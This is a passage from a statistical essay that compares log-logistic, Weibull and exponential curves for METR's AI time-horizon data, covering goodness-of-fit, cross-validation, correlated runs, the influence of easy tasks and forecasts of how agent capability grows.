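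There is also some evidence that none of the three curves describes the shorter tasks well. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how a task's difficulty for AI models depends on its human time, without assuming the shape of the relationship. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily with the logarithm of human time elsewhere. Over the same range, the log-logistic in the example falls from 98% to 84% and the Weibull from 96% to 81%. If their finding is right, both curves show a decline where there is almost none, and calculating a 99% horizon from a four-hour 50% horizon means extrapolating across that range.

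### The long tail recedes as agents improve

The task lengths at which the curves separate are multiples of h, so they increase as agents get better. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours, so eight times h is about 96 hours, more than two working weeks.

The longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 are 30 hours long. The table shows how many tasks of that length METR would need in order to reject the log-logistic if the Weibull were true, with β still at 0.8 and both curves known exactly.

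| 50% horizon | 30 hours as a multiple of h | Log-logistic | Weibull | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 | 6.2% | 0.7% | 100 |
| 4 hours | 7.5 | 16.6% | 10.9% | 300 |
| 12 hours | 2.5 | 32.5% | 30.8% | 6,600 |
| 16 hours | 1.9 | 37.7% | 36.9% | 32,000 |

The first row is close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's position, and the last is close to METR's lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview. Thirty-hour tasks would have helped a lot in working out the shape of the earlier model's curve, but they are almost no help with the later model's. If horizons keep growing sixfold in nine months, a task eight times as long as the best agent's horizon today will be only 1.3 times as long as the best agent's horizon nine months from now.

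If the curve is flatter, even longer tasks are needed to tell the two models apart. Because κ is proportional to β, the matched log-logistic and Weibull both depend on task length only through (t/h)^β. With β = 0.6, the success rates in the first table for eight times h therefore occur at sixteen times h. Opus 4.6 seems to have about this slope, since METR's March figures imply an 80% horizon of roughly 1 hour 10 minutes, alongside the 50% horizon of 12 hours. Telling the two curves apart with 270 tasks would then require tasks that each take a person about 192 hours.

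The short tail, by contrast, becomes easier to measure as the 50% horizon rises. If that horizon goes from 4 to 12 hours and the slope stays at 0.8, the 99% horizon rises from 46 seconds to a little over two minutes under the log-logistic, and from 9 seconds to 28 under the Weibull. Tasks this long are easier to write and time than tasks of a few seconds, though researchers would still need hundreds of them.

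In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended tasks. Comparing the curves requires longer tasks, but adding open-ended ones makes the results harder to interpret. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment than on coding, so if the longest tasks are also the most open-ended, a steep fall in success could come from the kind of work rather than its length.

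## Goodness-of-fit comparisons on the observed tasks

Although long tasks are scarce, researchers can still compare how well different curves fit the tasks METR already has. Ord made the first comparison in May 2025. Kwa and colleagues had plotted six agents' success rates on the 170 tasks as bars, one for each band of task length, and drawn METR's log-logistic curve over them. Ord added an exponential curve for each agent. Both curves are S-shaped on the figure's logarithmic time axis. Judging by eye, without calculating a measure of fit, he found the exponential better for some agents, worse for others, and about as good overall. He preferred the exponential because it was simpler.

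Ord also tested the constant-hazard model's prediction that the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, against METR's estimate of 15. Ord considered the gap within the margin of error, and for a single agent it probably is. But Kwa and colleagues found that 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons across models. The exponential gives a ratio of only 3.1, so it tends to overestimate the 80% horizon. A Weibull gives a ratio of four at κ = 0.82 and six at κ = 0.63.

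The results for people fitted the exponential worse. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which under a constant hazard would mean 6% at twelve hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time at that length. Ord pointed this out himself and suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that pooling people of different abilities had made the decline look slower than it was for any one of them.

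Ord also compared his exponentials with log-logistics that were not quite the best-fitting ones, though he could not have known this. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), METR's software penalised steep slopes until 3 March 2026, which made every fitted curve slightly too flat.

Ord called his results "merely suggestive" and asked for a formal statistical comparison. He did not know whether the pattern would hold on other tasks. He claimed that, until someone had worked out the precise fits, the data did not justify assuming that the hazard changes.

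### How information criteria score a curve

A formal comparison usually starts from the likelihood, L. This is the probability that a curve gives to the observed passes and fails once its parameters have been set to make that probability as high as possible. An extra parameter can never lower the maximum likelihood, so a comparison on likelihood alone favours the more flexible curve. Information criteria add a charge for each parameter. The two common ones are the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria:

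AIC = 2m − 2 ln L

BIC = m · ln n − 2 ln L

Here m is the number of parameters and n the number of independent observations. Lower scores are better, and only differences between scores matter. If two curves seemed equally plausible beforehand, a BIC difference of Δ gives odds of roughly e^(Δ/2) to 1 in favour of the lower-scoring one, so a difference of 6 gives odds of about 20 to 1.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 independent tasks once each, 20 at each of five lengths. It passes 15 of the one-hour tasks, 13 of the two-hour, 10 of the four-hour, 7 of the eight-hour and 5 of the sixteen-hour. These invented results are close to what a log-logistic curve with a four-hour horizon and β = 0.8 predicts. The table gives the scores of the best-fitting curve of each type.

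| Curve | Parameters | ln L | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | −65.70 | 133.40 | 136.01 |
| Weibull | 2 | −62.32 | 128.63 | 133.84 |
| Log-logistic | 2 | −62.27 | 128.54 | 133.75 |
| Log-logistic, β fixed at 1 | 1 | −62.57 | 127.15 | 129.75 |

The exponential does worst even though it is penalized for only one parameter. The Weibull and the ordinary log-logistic have two parameters each, so their penalties are equal and they differ on both criteria only through their likelihoods. Their fitted curves stay within about two percentage points of each other at all five task lengths, so the results are almost equally probable under either model. The log-logistic's lead of 0.09 corresponds to odds of 1.05 to 1. If the success rates stayed exactly the same, it would take about 7,000 tasks with this mix of lengths to raise the odds to 20 to 1.

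The last row bears on Ord's argument from simplicity because it shows that having one parameter is not a special advantage of the exponential. Hilton's contest of random draws, in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, predicts a slope of 1 without using the data. A log-logistic with that slope has one adjustable parameter, like the exponential, and beats it by 6.3 points in the example. Some real slopes are further from 1 (Hilton's figure for o1 is 0.74), and for some agents fixing the slope at 1 would worsen the fit more than it does here.

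Even without Hilton's theory, the second parameter can add little to the total number of parameters. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems, describes the logistic as more flexible than exponential decay but as requiring an extra free parameter per model. This is true if each model has its own slope, in which case 14 models need 28 parameters instead of 14. But METR and Nguyen and Fithian have also fitted log-logistics in which all models share one slope, so 14 models need only 15 parameters.

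### Hamilton's comparison

In January 2026, Hamilton ran the kind of formal comparison Ord had asked for, but between the Weibull and the log-logistic. He fitted both to METR's data for each language model and compared their BIC scores. The Weibull scored better for seven models and the log-logistic for the other seven. He also fitted all the language models together in a hierarchical model, which assumes that their parameters come from a common distribution, so the estimates for models with uninformative results draw on data from the rest. Here the log-logistic had a slightly better BIC. After METR released new data, he reran the analysis in early February with Claude Opus included and found no real change.

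A seven–seven split is the most likely outcome if neither curve has an advantage. Even a lopsided split would have been hard to interpret, because tasks whose results happen to suit the Weibull would suit it for several models at once. A count of wins also leaves out the margins, so a model for which one curve leads by 0.1 points counts as much as one for which it leads by 10. Hamilton's explanation was that the curves are nearly identical where most of the data lie. He advised remaining agnostic about much longer tasks, though the Weibull seemed to him the more natural account of how agents fail.

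Hamilton also found that κ, the Weibull's shape parameter, was below 1 for every language model he tested and for people. The leading models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, while people had about 0.37. He found no relation between κ and a model's size. More capable models had longer horizons, but their success curves had much the same shape. Hamilton was cautious about these results because each fit estimates two correlated parameters from limited data, and the older models fail so early that their values mean little. He considered GPT-2's value uninterpretable.

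The values of κ agree well with Hilton's published slopes for the log-logistic. A Weibull that is as steep at the 50% horizon as a log-logistic with slope β has κ = 0.72β. Hilton's slope for people, 0.56, converts to a κ of 0.40, close to Hamilton's 0.37. His slopes for AI models convert to values from 0.51 to 0.81. The low κ is therefore not peculiar to the Weibull, since with either curve success declines more gradually than under a constant hazard, and more gradually for people than for AI models. The agreement is not independent confirmation, because both analyses use METR's data.

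The comparison with people needs some caution, because many human failures came from giving up early or lacking the right expertise. If people gave up on short tasks as well as long ones, the human curve would be lower at the short end and so flatter. Part of the gap between 0.37 and the models' values could come from how METR recruited and paid people.

### Why the exponential lost and the other two tied

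In February 2026, Ord wrote that AI agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". He had called the constant-hazard model a default that would take some evidence to overturn, and he accepted that Hamilton's analysis had supplied that evidence. He was convinced because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been enough, he explained, because a curve that generalises another always fits at least as well.

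This argument works because the exponential is a special case of the Weibull, with κ equal to 1. If the exponential is right, the estimate of κ should differ from 1 only by chance, and a 95% confidence interval should include 1 about 95% of the time. In the example with 100 tasks, the estimate is 0.57 with an interval from about 0.26 to 0.89, which excludes 1. An equivalent test compares the likelihoods. Adding κ as a free parameter raises 2 ln L by 6.8. If the exponential were right, the increase would exceed 3.84 only one time in twenty.

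Hamilton calculated his intervals by resampling individual results, and reported that resampling whole tasks gave similar ones. Resampling tasks accounts for the tendency of an agent's runs on the same task to agree, but not for similarity between tasks in the same family. With families of three and a correlation of 0.5 between their tasks, the intervals should be about 1.4 times as wide. Intervals that wide could include the exponential (κ = 1) for a model with κ near 0.9, but are less likely to for one near 0.6.

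All 14 estimates fall below 1, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. If 14 independent estimates were equally likely to fall on either side of 1, all would fall below it about once in 16,000 tries. These 14 share their tasks and recorded human times, so anything in the data that flattens one model's curve flattens the others too. The fits establish that a single exponential describes success rates on METR's suite poorly, but they leave open whether an agent's hazard falls as it works through a task, since a mixture of easier and harder tasks can produce the same curve.

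Ord also couldn't explain the fit for Claude Opus 4.5. The model had a very long 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon, so he expected it to have a low κ, as people do. The fit instead gave it a κ similar to other AI models' and a scale parameter similar to people's. He suspected noise in the results for individual models.

Dividing the hazard by some factor at all times multiplies every horizon by that factor only if the hazard is constant. In the version of the 2025 essay published by the research group Forethought, Ord added that this holds whatever the curve. Under a Weibull with κ = 0.6, however, halving the hazard makes every horizon 2^(1/0.6), or about 3.2, times as long, and cutting it by about a third doubles them. Under the log-logistic, halving the hazard lengthens the 50% horizon by a larger factor than the 80% horizon. So we cannot infer how fast the hazard is falling from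 the growth of horizons unless we already know the curve.

No value of κ turns a Weibull into a log-logistic, so an interval for κ cannot decide between them. Tests for non-nested curves compare the difference in log-likelihood with how much that difference varies from task to task. In the example, the log-logistic's log-likelihood is higher by 0.04, with a standard error of 0.27, so the difference is not statistically significant.

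Another approach is to nest both curves in a more general one with a third parameter, θ:

S(t) = (1 + θ · (t/s)^κ)^(−1/θ)

At θ = 1 this is a log-logistic with slope κ, and as θ approaches 0 it becomes a Weibull, with s setting the time scale in both cases. With the 100 tasks in the example, a 95% interval for θ would contain both values, so estimating θ would not distinguish the two curves. The log-likelihood at each value is within 0.07 of the highest that any curve could reach, and the interval excludes only values of θ whose log-likelihood is more than about 1.9 below the maximum.

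Ord slightly prefers the Weibull even though the log-logistic fits slightly better, so his preference comes from what he found plausible beforehand. The Weibull is the standard next step after the exponential in survival analysis, and it still assumes that an agent can fail at any point during a task. Someone who thinks of a long task mainly as a harder task could just as reasonably prefer the log-logistic, for which Hilton gives a rationale. When the data are this evenly balanced, they barely change such preferences. A person who starts out thinking the Weibull twice as likely as the log-logistic would still give it odds of about 1.9 to 1 after seeing the example's results.

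*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) found the same difficulty in modeling how ability grows over time. Four growth curves fit METR's data about equally well, with scores at most about six points apart. Yet the average forecast for when horizons reach 125 years is July 2032 under a linear trend in ability and December 2029 under a quadratic one. Moss concluded that the choice among these curves must also rest mostly on prior beliefs.

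### Runs, tasks or families

BIC depends on the sample size, n, which can be counted in several ways in METR's data. Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks in 79 families, and with six runs per task each agent produces 1,368 results. The penalty for an extra parameter, ln n, is 4.4 if n counts families, 5.4 if it counts tasks and 7.2 if it counts runs. This choice can matter when the exponential and the Weibull have close BIC scores. It doesn't affect the comparison between the Weibull and the log-logistic, because both receive the same penalty.

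The likelihood is more sensitive to the choice. Suppose the agent in the example runs each of its 100 tasks six times and always gets the same result on a given task. The extra runs add no information about how success declines with length, but an analysis that treats them as independent multiplies every log-likelihood by six. The Weibull's BIC advantage over the exponential then grows from 2.2 points to 34.2, which raises the implied odds from about 3:1 to about 27,000,000:1.

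Real runs agree less than that. At the correlation of two-thirds suggested by GPT-5's results on tasks of around two hours, six runs carry about as much information as 1.4 independent ones, and differences in log-likelihood are roughly 4.3 times too large. Nguyen and Fithian call the assumption of independence "certainly wrong", but add that this does not necessarily make the fitted success curves wrong. When every task has the same number of runs, counting runs instead of tasks multiplies all the log-likelihoods by the same number. This doesn't change the best-fitting curves, or their ranking when they have equally many parameters. It distorts only the margins between them, so it affects a seven–seven count of wins less than any claim about how decisively one curve won.

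METR avoids most of the problem by averaging an agent's runs on a task into one success rate before fitting. If we read its square-root family weights as counts, the 228 tasks amount to between 106 and 134 observations, depending on how the family sizes are distributed. This weighting, unlike counting runs, can change which curve fits best, because a large family of tasks of similar length loses influence and the fit then depends more on other lengths. The square root is a compromise between counting tasks and counting families, so a BIC calculated from the weighted likelihood has no exact sample size.

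METR has also tried a model that allows for correlated runs. In this model, all of an agent's runs on a task share one success probability, which can differ from the curve's prediction for that length. METR set the size of these differences so that two runs on the same task have a correlation of 0.1, far below the two-thirds in GPT-5's case. With eight runs per task, treating the runs as independent overstates the evidence by a factor of 1.7 if the correlation is 0.1 and 5.7 if it is two-thirds.

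### The influence of very easy tasks

Even after correcting for correlated runs, the comparison is sensitive to results on very short tasks, because log-likelihood heavily penalises a curve that gives a low probability to what actually happens. With a four-hour horizon and β = 0.8, the log-logistic gives the agent a 1% chance of failing a 46-second task, and the matching Weibull gives it 2.5%. One failure on such a task moves the BIC comparison 1.8 points towards the Weibull, and cancelling that takes about 60 successes on equally short tasks. In the earlier example, all 100 tasks between one and sixteen hours together moved it by 0.09 points. Refitting the curves would reduce the effect, but a scoring error in one of the 66 tasks that take less than a minute could still decide which curve has the better BIC for a given agent.

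METR's March note shows how strongly easy tasks affect a fit to real data. Agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and the logistic curve can fit those failures only by flattening everywhere. METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes and fitted the curve again. Although this change only improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. One curve may therefore fit METR's suite better than another only because it allows for stray failures on tasks that take seconds or minutes, which is weak evidence about tasks that take days.

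## Predicting tasks left out of the fit

An information criterion scores a curve on the same results it was fitted to, then adds a penalty for flexibility. In cross-validation, researchers fit the curve to some of the results and score its predictions for the rest. This method needs no separate penalty because a curve flexible enough to follow chance results usually predicts the left-out ones badly.

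Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, ran this check for METR's March note on modelling choices. For each pair of agent and task family, he refitted the curve without that agent's runs on that family, then compared the curve's predictions with those runs. He left out whole families because an agent's results on four crosswords would partly reveal its result on a fifth.

Barry scored the predictions in two ways, and on both a lower score is better. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability of a pass and the result, counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the curve predicted for the actual result. If an agent fails a task on which the curve predicted an 80% chance of success, the Brier score is 0.64 and the log score is 1.6. If the curve predicted a 99.9% chance, the Brier score rises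 only to 1.0, but the log score rises to 6.9.

### The curves METR compared

Barry tried eleven alternatives to METR's standard log-logistic. One gives all agents the same slope, so that only their horizons differ. Two others allow for stray failures on trivial tasks, and one of these also allows for correlated runs. He also fitted the Weibull and a curve based on the Cauchy distribution, which has extremely heavy tails at both ends. For the example agent with a four-hour horizon, a Cauchy curve as steep at four hours as the log-logistic predicts 17% success on 64-hour tasks, compared with 10% for the log-logistic and 3% for the Weibull. Two more alternatives fit the logistic and Cauchy curves by least squares, which reduces the influence of results to which a curve assigns almost no probability.

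The remaining four assume no formula. LOESS, or local regression, fits a separate line around each task length, using the nearest half of the data. A rolling average takes the success rate on all tasks within a factor of two of that length. The other two, a monotone spline and isotonic regression, can take almost any shape as long as success never rises with length.

The common-slope logistic predicted the hidden results best on both scores. LOESS, the Weibull and most of the other logistic variants came next, with about equal scores. The Weibull and the log-logistic are therefore as close in cross-validation as they were in the BIC comparison. We should expect a near-tie at these task lengths. If the log-logistic in the four-hour example is exactly right, its average log score on one-hour tasks is about 0.56, and the matching Weibull's is only 0.001 worse.

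METR had just removed a penalty that pulled every agent's slope towards zero. Barry tried pulling each slope towards the average instead, which seemed easier to justify. Predictions improved as he strengthened this penalty, and were best when all the slopes were the same. A common slope can predict best even if the agents' true slopes differ. For example, if true slopes typically differ from the average by 0.1, while an estimate from one agent's results is typically off by 0.2, the average is the better guess for most agents, even though it is slightly wrong for nearly all of them.

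The comparison may be flawed because Barry hid one agent's runs on a family but kept the other agents' runs, which also affect the common slope. Agents tend to succeed on the same tasks, so the common slope still reflected some indirect information about the hidden runs. Nguyen and Fithian fixed this by hiding each family for all agents at once, and the common slope still predicted better than separate slopes on 11 of their 12 measures.

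The choice of curve matters most for Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks. The horizons in the table are approximate because they were calculated backwards from corrected values and percentage changes in METR's note. The last two columns are calculated from each curve's formula and aren't supported by any results at those task lengths.

| Curve fitted to Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Success at 40 hours | Success at 120 hours |
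|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic, own slope | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 33% | 20% |
| Log-logistic, own slope, at most 99.5% success | 11 h 15 min | 1 h 17 min | 31% | 18% |
| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 8 min | 27% | 11% |
| Log-logistic, common slope | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 36 min | 21% | 10% |

Across the methods Barry considered reasonable, the model's 50% horizon varies by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Most other agents' horizons vary less. At 120 hours, replacing the agent's own slope with the common one halves the predicted success rate, about as large a change as switching to the Weibull. Even if the log-logistic were certain to be the right type of curve, most of the uncertainty about three-week tasks would remain.

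### How easy tasks set the long end

Stray failures on easy tasks flatten the whole log-logistic curve, which is why Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 when Barry changed its failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Suppose an agent passes 90% of a set of easy tasks on which the curve predicts 99.9%. The average log score on those tasks is 0.69, compared with 0.33 if the curve predicted 90%, so a flatter curve reduces the penalty.

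Flattening the curve lowers it for short tasks and raises it for long ones. The curves before and after Barry's change cross between five and six hours, at a success rate of a little over 60%. The original curve is flatter, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. At forty hours it predicts 33% success, while the steeper curve predicts about 20%. A better record on ten-minute tasks therefore greatly lowers the predicted success rate on week-long ones.

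The reduction was substantial only for Opus 4.6. A weaker agent's curve crosses 50% at a length with many tasks on both sides, and the results on those tasks constrain the crossing. METR's suite has no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the right-hand end of Opus 4.6's curve, so stray failures can move it freely. The heavy tail of this model's log-logistic therefore partly reflects how often it fails trivial tasks.

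Local methods avoid this problem, because failures on ten-minute tasks don't affect a line fitted around ten hours. But they need enough results near the length in question. When Barry varied the recorded task lengths at random to imitate timing errors, Opus 4.6's LOESS curve sometimes never fell to 50%.

### One conversion from time to difficulty

Nguyen and Fithian improved on the common-slope logistic by dropping METR's assumption that difficulty follows a straight line in the logarithm of human time. They used a spline instead, which is a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces joined end to end. The spline can bend at four points within the range of task lengths but can never fall, so longer tasks are never easier on average.

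All 26 AI models share the same spline, f. Each has its own ability, α, and they share a slope, β:

ln [S(t) / (1 − S(t))] = α − β · f(log₂ t)

The spline probably worked because all the agents shared it. METR's earlier attempts fitted a separate spline to each agent and didn't beat the common-slope logistic, whereas a shared spline uses every agent's results to help locate the bends.

Nguyen and Fithian's other model uses item response theory more fully. Each task has a hidden difficulty, which is the spline's value at its length plus an offset for its family and another for the task itself. The typical size of the offsets can change with length. An extra parameter accounts for how much repeated runs tend to agree. They get a success curve by averaging the chance of success over the spread of difficulty at each length.

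They split the 79 families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Their 12 measures combine four scores with three ways of weighting tasks: equally, by family, and by METR's square-root compromise. Two of the scores are the log and Brier scores, and the other two test the 50% and 80% horizons directly. For an 80% horizon of one hour, every failure on a shorter task adds a penalty of 0.8 points and every success on a longer one adds 0.2, so placing the horizon too high or too low raises the average penalty.

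Both new models scored better than the common-slope logistic on all 12 measures. For most individual AI models the advantage was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the evidence comes mainly from pooling them. The improvement is concentrated in AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. Their horizons fall in the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rises with task length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the revised horizons fall outside METR's original 95% intervals.

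For the strongest models, the logistic and the two new curves nearly coincide. For the weakest models, the three curves differ mainly in the tail. The improved predictions therefore show which curve fits better on tasks of a few minutes, but not on long tasks.

The spline also suggests that METR's horizons may measure general ability across the whole suite better than they measure the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities from their second model, the results matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the new model's own horizons did.

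In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) first estimated each task's difficulty only from which AI models solved it, without using human time. They then fitted a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time on METR's 170 original tasks, which explained 81% of the variation. Each unit of difficulty multiplied human time by about 2.26. They used this line to estimate human times for other benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Verified, and checked the estimates against the available time labels.

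The method cannot extend the curve to tasks that agents cannot yet do. For a benchmark of cybersecurity contests, Liu and colleagues dropped every task that no model had solved, because the difficulty of such a task can't be estimated reliably. A task that every agent fails could be slightly beyond them or far beyond them. The longest tasks are the most likely to have this problem.

### Growth over time is a separate curve

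Forecasts of when agents will handle month-long tasks involve another curve, which describes how ability grows from one release to the next. A success curve describes how one agent's success changes as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian, for example, fit their success curves without using release dates.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss's reanalysis of METR's data, compares four growth curves (linear, quadratic, a power of time, and one with a ceiling), but its results can easily be mistaken for evidence about the success curve. The four growth curves had nearly equal scores, which estimate how well each would predict results left out of the fit. Because all four used the same logistic link between ability, difficulty and success, these scores can't show whether a success curve is log-logistic or Weibull.

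Linear growth gives a one-month horizon by September 2028 on average, and quadratic growth gives one by November 2027. If growth has a ceiling, the horizon almost never reaches one month. These dates assume that difficulty keeps rising in a straight line with the logarithm of the time humans need, well past 30 hours. If month-long tasks are harder than that line implies, the dates move later, even if the growth trend is right.

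Moss also concluded that METR's 80% horizons were too long by roughly a factor of ten. He distinguished the success rate on a typical task of a given length from the average over all tasks of that length, which he called the marginal rate. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on a typical task, or odds of 9 to 1. If half of the tasks have odds 20 times lower and the other half 20 times higher, the success rates are 31% and 99.4%, and the average is only 65%. When the typical success rate is 50%, the harder and easier tasks balance, so the average is also 50%. Differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length therefore shorten the 80% horizon without changing the 50% one.

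For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated a typical 80% horizon of about 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes. Moss originally described METR's method as computing roughly the typical horizon.

Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the method is closer to the marginal one. All runs on tasks of about an hour, including unusually hard ones, contribute to the fitted curve at an hour, and METR never works out what a task of average difficulty would be. Moss accepted that the original description was wrong, but doubted that METR's figure corresponded to either definition. Barry agreed with Kwa, and argued that hidden differences in difficulty still affect a curve that ignores them, because they make the observed success rates decline more gradually and so flatten the fit.

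Barry had built a similar Bayesian model, also with the marginal definition, and his 80% horizons for recent leading models were about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the disagreement came from tasks whose human time is an expert's estimate. Moss had treated all recorded times alike, so an error in an estimate looked like a difference in difficulty. Barry had handled estimated and baselined tasks separately and calculated horizons only for the baselined ones. Moss thought this would explain the gap, and concluded that the 80% figures depend mostly on prior assumptions.

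The replies are more convincing than the original claim. For a model that Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's marginal 80% horizon was about 5 minutes and METR's was 42 minutes. LOESS, which smooths the observed success rates without any model of difficulty, provides a rough check. For Opus 4.6 it gives an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 7 minutes, three minutes from METR's. If the average success rate fell below 80% at around five minutes, a local fit should have shown it, since the suite has plenty of short tasks.

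### Predicting long tasks from short ones

In all these tests, the tasks left out fall within the same range of lengths as the tasks used for the fit. When Barry left out a family of two-hour tasks, the fit still included other tasks of one to four hours. A good score therefore shows that a curve predicts well within the range of observed lengths, which is much easier than predicting beyond the longest task.

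The few long tasks also have little influence on an average score. If a curve's predictions were ten percentage points too low on all five tasks of 16 hours or more, its Brier score, averaged equally over all tasks, would worsen by about 0.0002. For comparison, always guessing 50% gives a score of 0.25. Small differences on easier tasks would therefore hide an error that matters greatly for week-long projects.

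A stricter test would hold out the longest tasks. Researchers could fit each curve only to tasks under two hours, then score it only on tasks of eight hours or more. They would need to choose the cutoff and the candidate curves before looking at the results, because with so few long tasks, almost any curve will look good at some cutoff. Repeating the test at several cutoffs would show whether a curve's errors grow as it predicts further beyond the tasks it was fitted to.

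Nobody appears to have published a test of how well a model fitted to some of METR's tasks predicts the ones left out. Even a good result would apply only to tasks of up to 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian point out that there is no prior reason to expect new, longer tasks to follow the straight line seen so far, and that difficulty could level off or rise steeply beyond a day.

*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related comparison for work that divides into stages. Evaluators run an agent on each stage from a clean starting point, multiply the success rates and compare the product with the agent's success rate on the whole job. If an agent makes each of four repairs 80% of the time, the product is about 41%. If the same agent completes the whole job only 10% of the time, its success rate is about a quarter of the product.

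The results that Peng and colleagues cite are not yet full tests of this kind, but they show that success on short stages can be a very poor guide to performance on longer work. On SWE-Milestone, a benchmark of 98 steps in the development of real programs, agents score about 80% or higher when each step starts from a correct version of the program. When agents have to build on their own earlier work, the best score is 38%.

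If every stage of a project is equally risky, multiplying the stage success rates gives the exponential curve. A project success rate below that product would therefore mean that success within a project falls faster than the exponential predicts, while fits to METR's suite suggest a slower fall. Both can be true, because METR's eight-hour tasks are different tasks from its one-hour ones, not longer versions of them. Having to build on its own mistakes may affect an agent more in a continuous project than in a self-contained task.

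*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found, across 10,664 runs by nine models, that agents that seem reliable on 8-step tasks can fail almost all 32-step tasks, and that results on short tasks give no warning of this unless someone fits a curve to them. But the curve gives a useful warning only if its shape continues past the longest task in the fit, which can be tested by fitting it to short tasks and predicting success on longer ones.

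### Borrowing the tails of weaker agents

Weaker agents have already attempted tasks far beyond their horizons. METR's tasks of 8 to 30 hours, for example, are 32 to 120 times as long as a 15-minute horizon. If all agents' success curves have the same shape, these results could fill in the missing part of the curve for the strongest agents.

The table shows how many successes each curve predicts if an agent attempts each of the 31 long tasks once. The predictions use the same slopes as the four-hour example (β = 0.8 and κ = 0.577), treated as known.

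| 50% horizon | Log-logistic | Weibull | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.3 | 0.05 | practically 0 |
| 1 hour | 3.7 | 1.7 | 0.01 |
| 4 hours | 8.9 | 8.1 | 3.8 |

Results from the weakest agent would best distinguish the two models. It has a 74% chance of at least one success under the log-logistic and a 5% chance under the Weibull, so any success would favour the log-logistic by about 15 to 1. For the agent with a one-hour horizon, the two predictions are little more than one standard deviation apart.

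But a test that depends on one success is also easy to distort. If two of the 31 tasks are far easier for agents than their recorded length suggests, a weak agent that solves both exceeds the log-logistic's prediction. Other weak agents would probably solve the same two, so testing ten of them would add little. Nguyen and Fithian's three curves differ in the tail for these models, so even the weak agents' tails depend partly on the choice of formula.

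It is also uncertain whether agents share a common shape. The common slope predicts best, and Ord observed that the Weibull's κ had changed little as models improved, which both support a shared shape. But in Zhao's log-logistic fits to Time Horizon 1.1, the agents with the longest horizons have flatter curves. Slopes are between 0.79 and 1.01 for seven leading agents with horizons under six hours, and between 0.61 and 0.69 for the three with horizons over seven hours. At ten times an agent's horizon, a slope of 1.01 gives a success rate of 9%, and a slope of 0.61 gives 20%.

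The flattening could be another effect of easy tasks. After Barry removed Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes, the model's new horizons implied a slope of at least 0.9, well within the range of the weaker agents. This result gives some support for a common shape, but it comes from one model and altered data.

The slope also depends on the tasks. In Zhao's fits, GPT-5 has a slope of 1.11 on METR's original suite and 0.79 on Time Horizon 1.1, a larger change than the difference between most pairs of agents on the same suite. For tasks ten times as long as GPT-5's horizon, the predicted success rate is 7% with the first slope and 14% with the second. These are single estimates without confidence intervals, and some of the change is probably noise. But if changing the tasks can double the same model's predicted success rate on long tasks, a decline borrowed from a weaker agent also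 depends on the tasks used to measure it.

How slowly a weak agent's success declines over tasks of 8 to 30 hours depends on how much those tasks vary in difficulty, and in particular on how many are unusually easy. For Opus 4.6, the corresponding decline depends on the variation among tasks of roughly 100 to 1,000 hours, which nobody has measured. This is the main obstacle to using a weak agent's decline to predict a strong agent's. Fewer of the longer tasks might be unusually easy, because a task with many parts is more likely to contain at least one hard part. In that case, a strong agent's success would fall faster than we would predict from the weak agent's.

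Researchers could test part of the assumption by comparing agents at the same multiple of their horizons. If the assumption holds, an agent with a one-hour horizon should succeed on four-hour tasks as often as an agent with a four-hour horizon succeeds on 16-hour tasks. For Opus 4.6, the longest tasks in the suite are too close to the agent's horizon for this comparison to reach the lengths where the log-logistic and Weibull curves diverge.

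## Errors in the recorded length of the longest tasks

All the fits so far treat a task's recorded human time as exact, but it is either the geometric mean of a few successful timings or a researcher's estimate. Most tasks of eight hours or more have only an estimate.

According to Kwa and colleagues, these estimates draw on test runs that didn't follow the strict timing rules and on the measured lengths of similar tasks. Researchers sometimes also consult an expert. In the January update, METR revised the recorded human times of 26 tasks that stayed in the suite.

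### How far off the recorded times are

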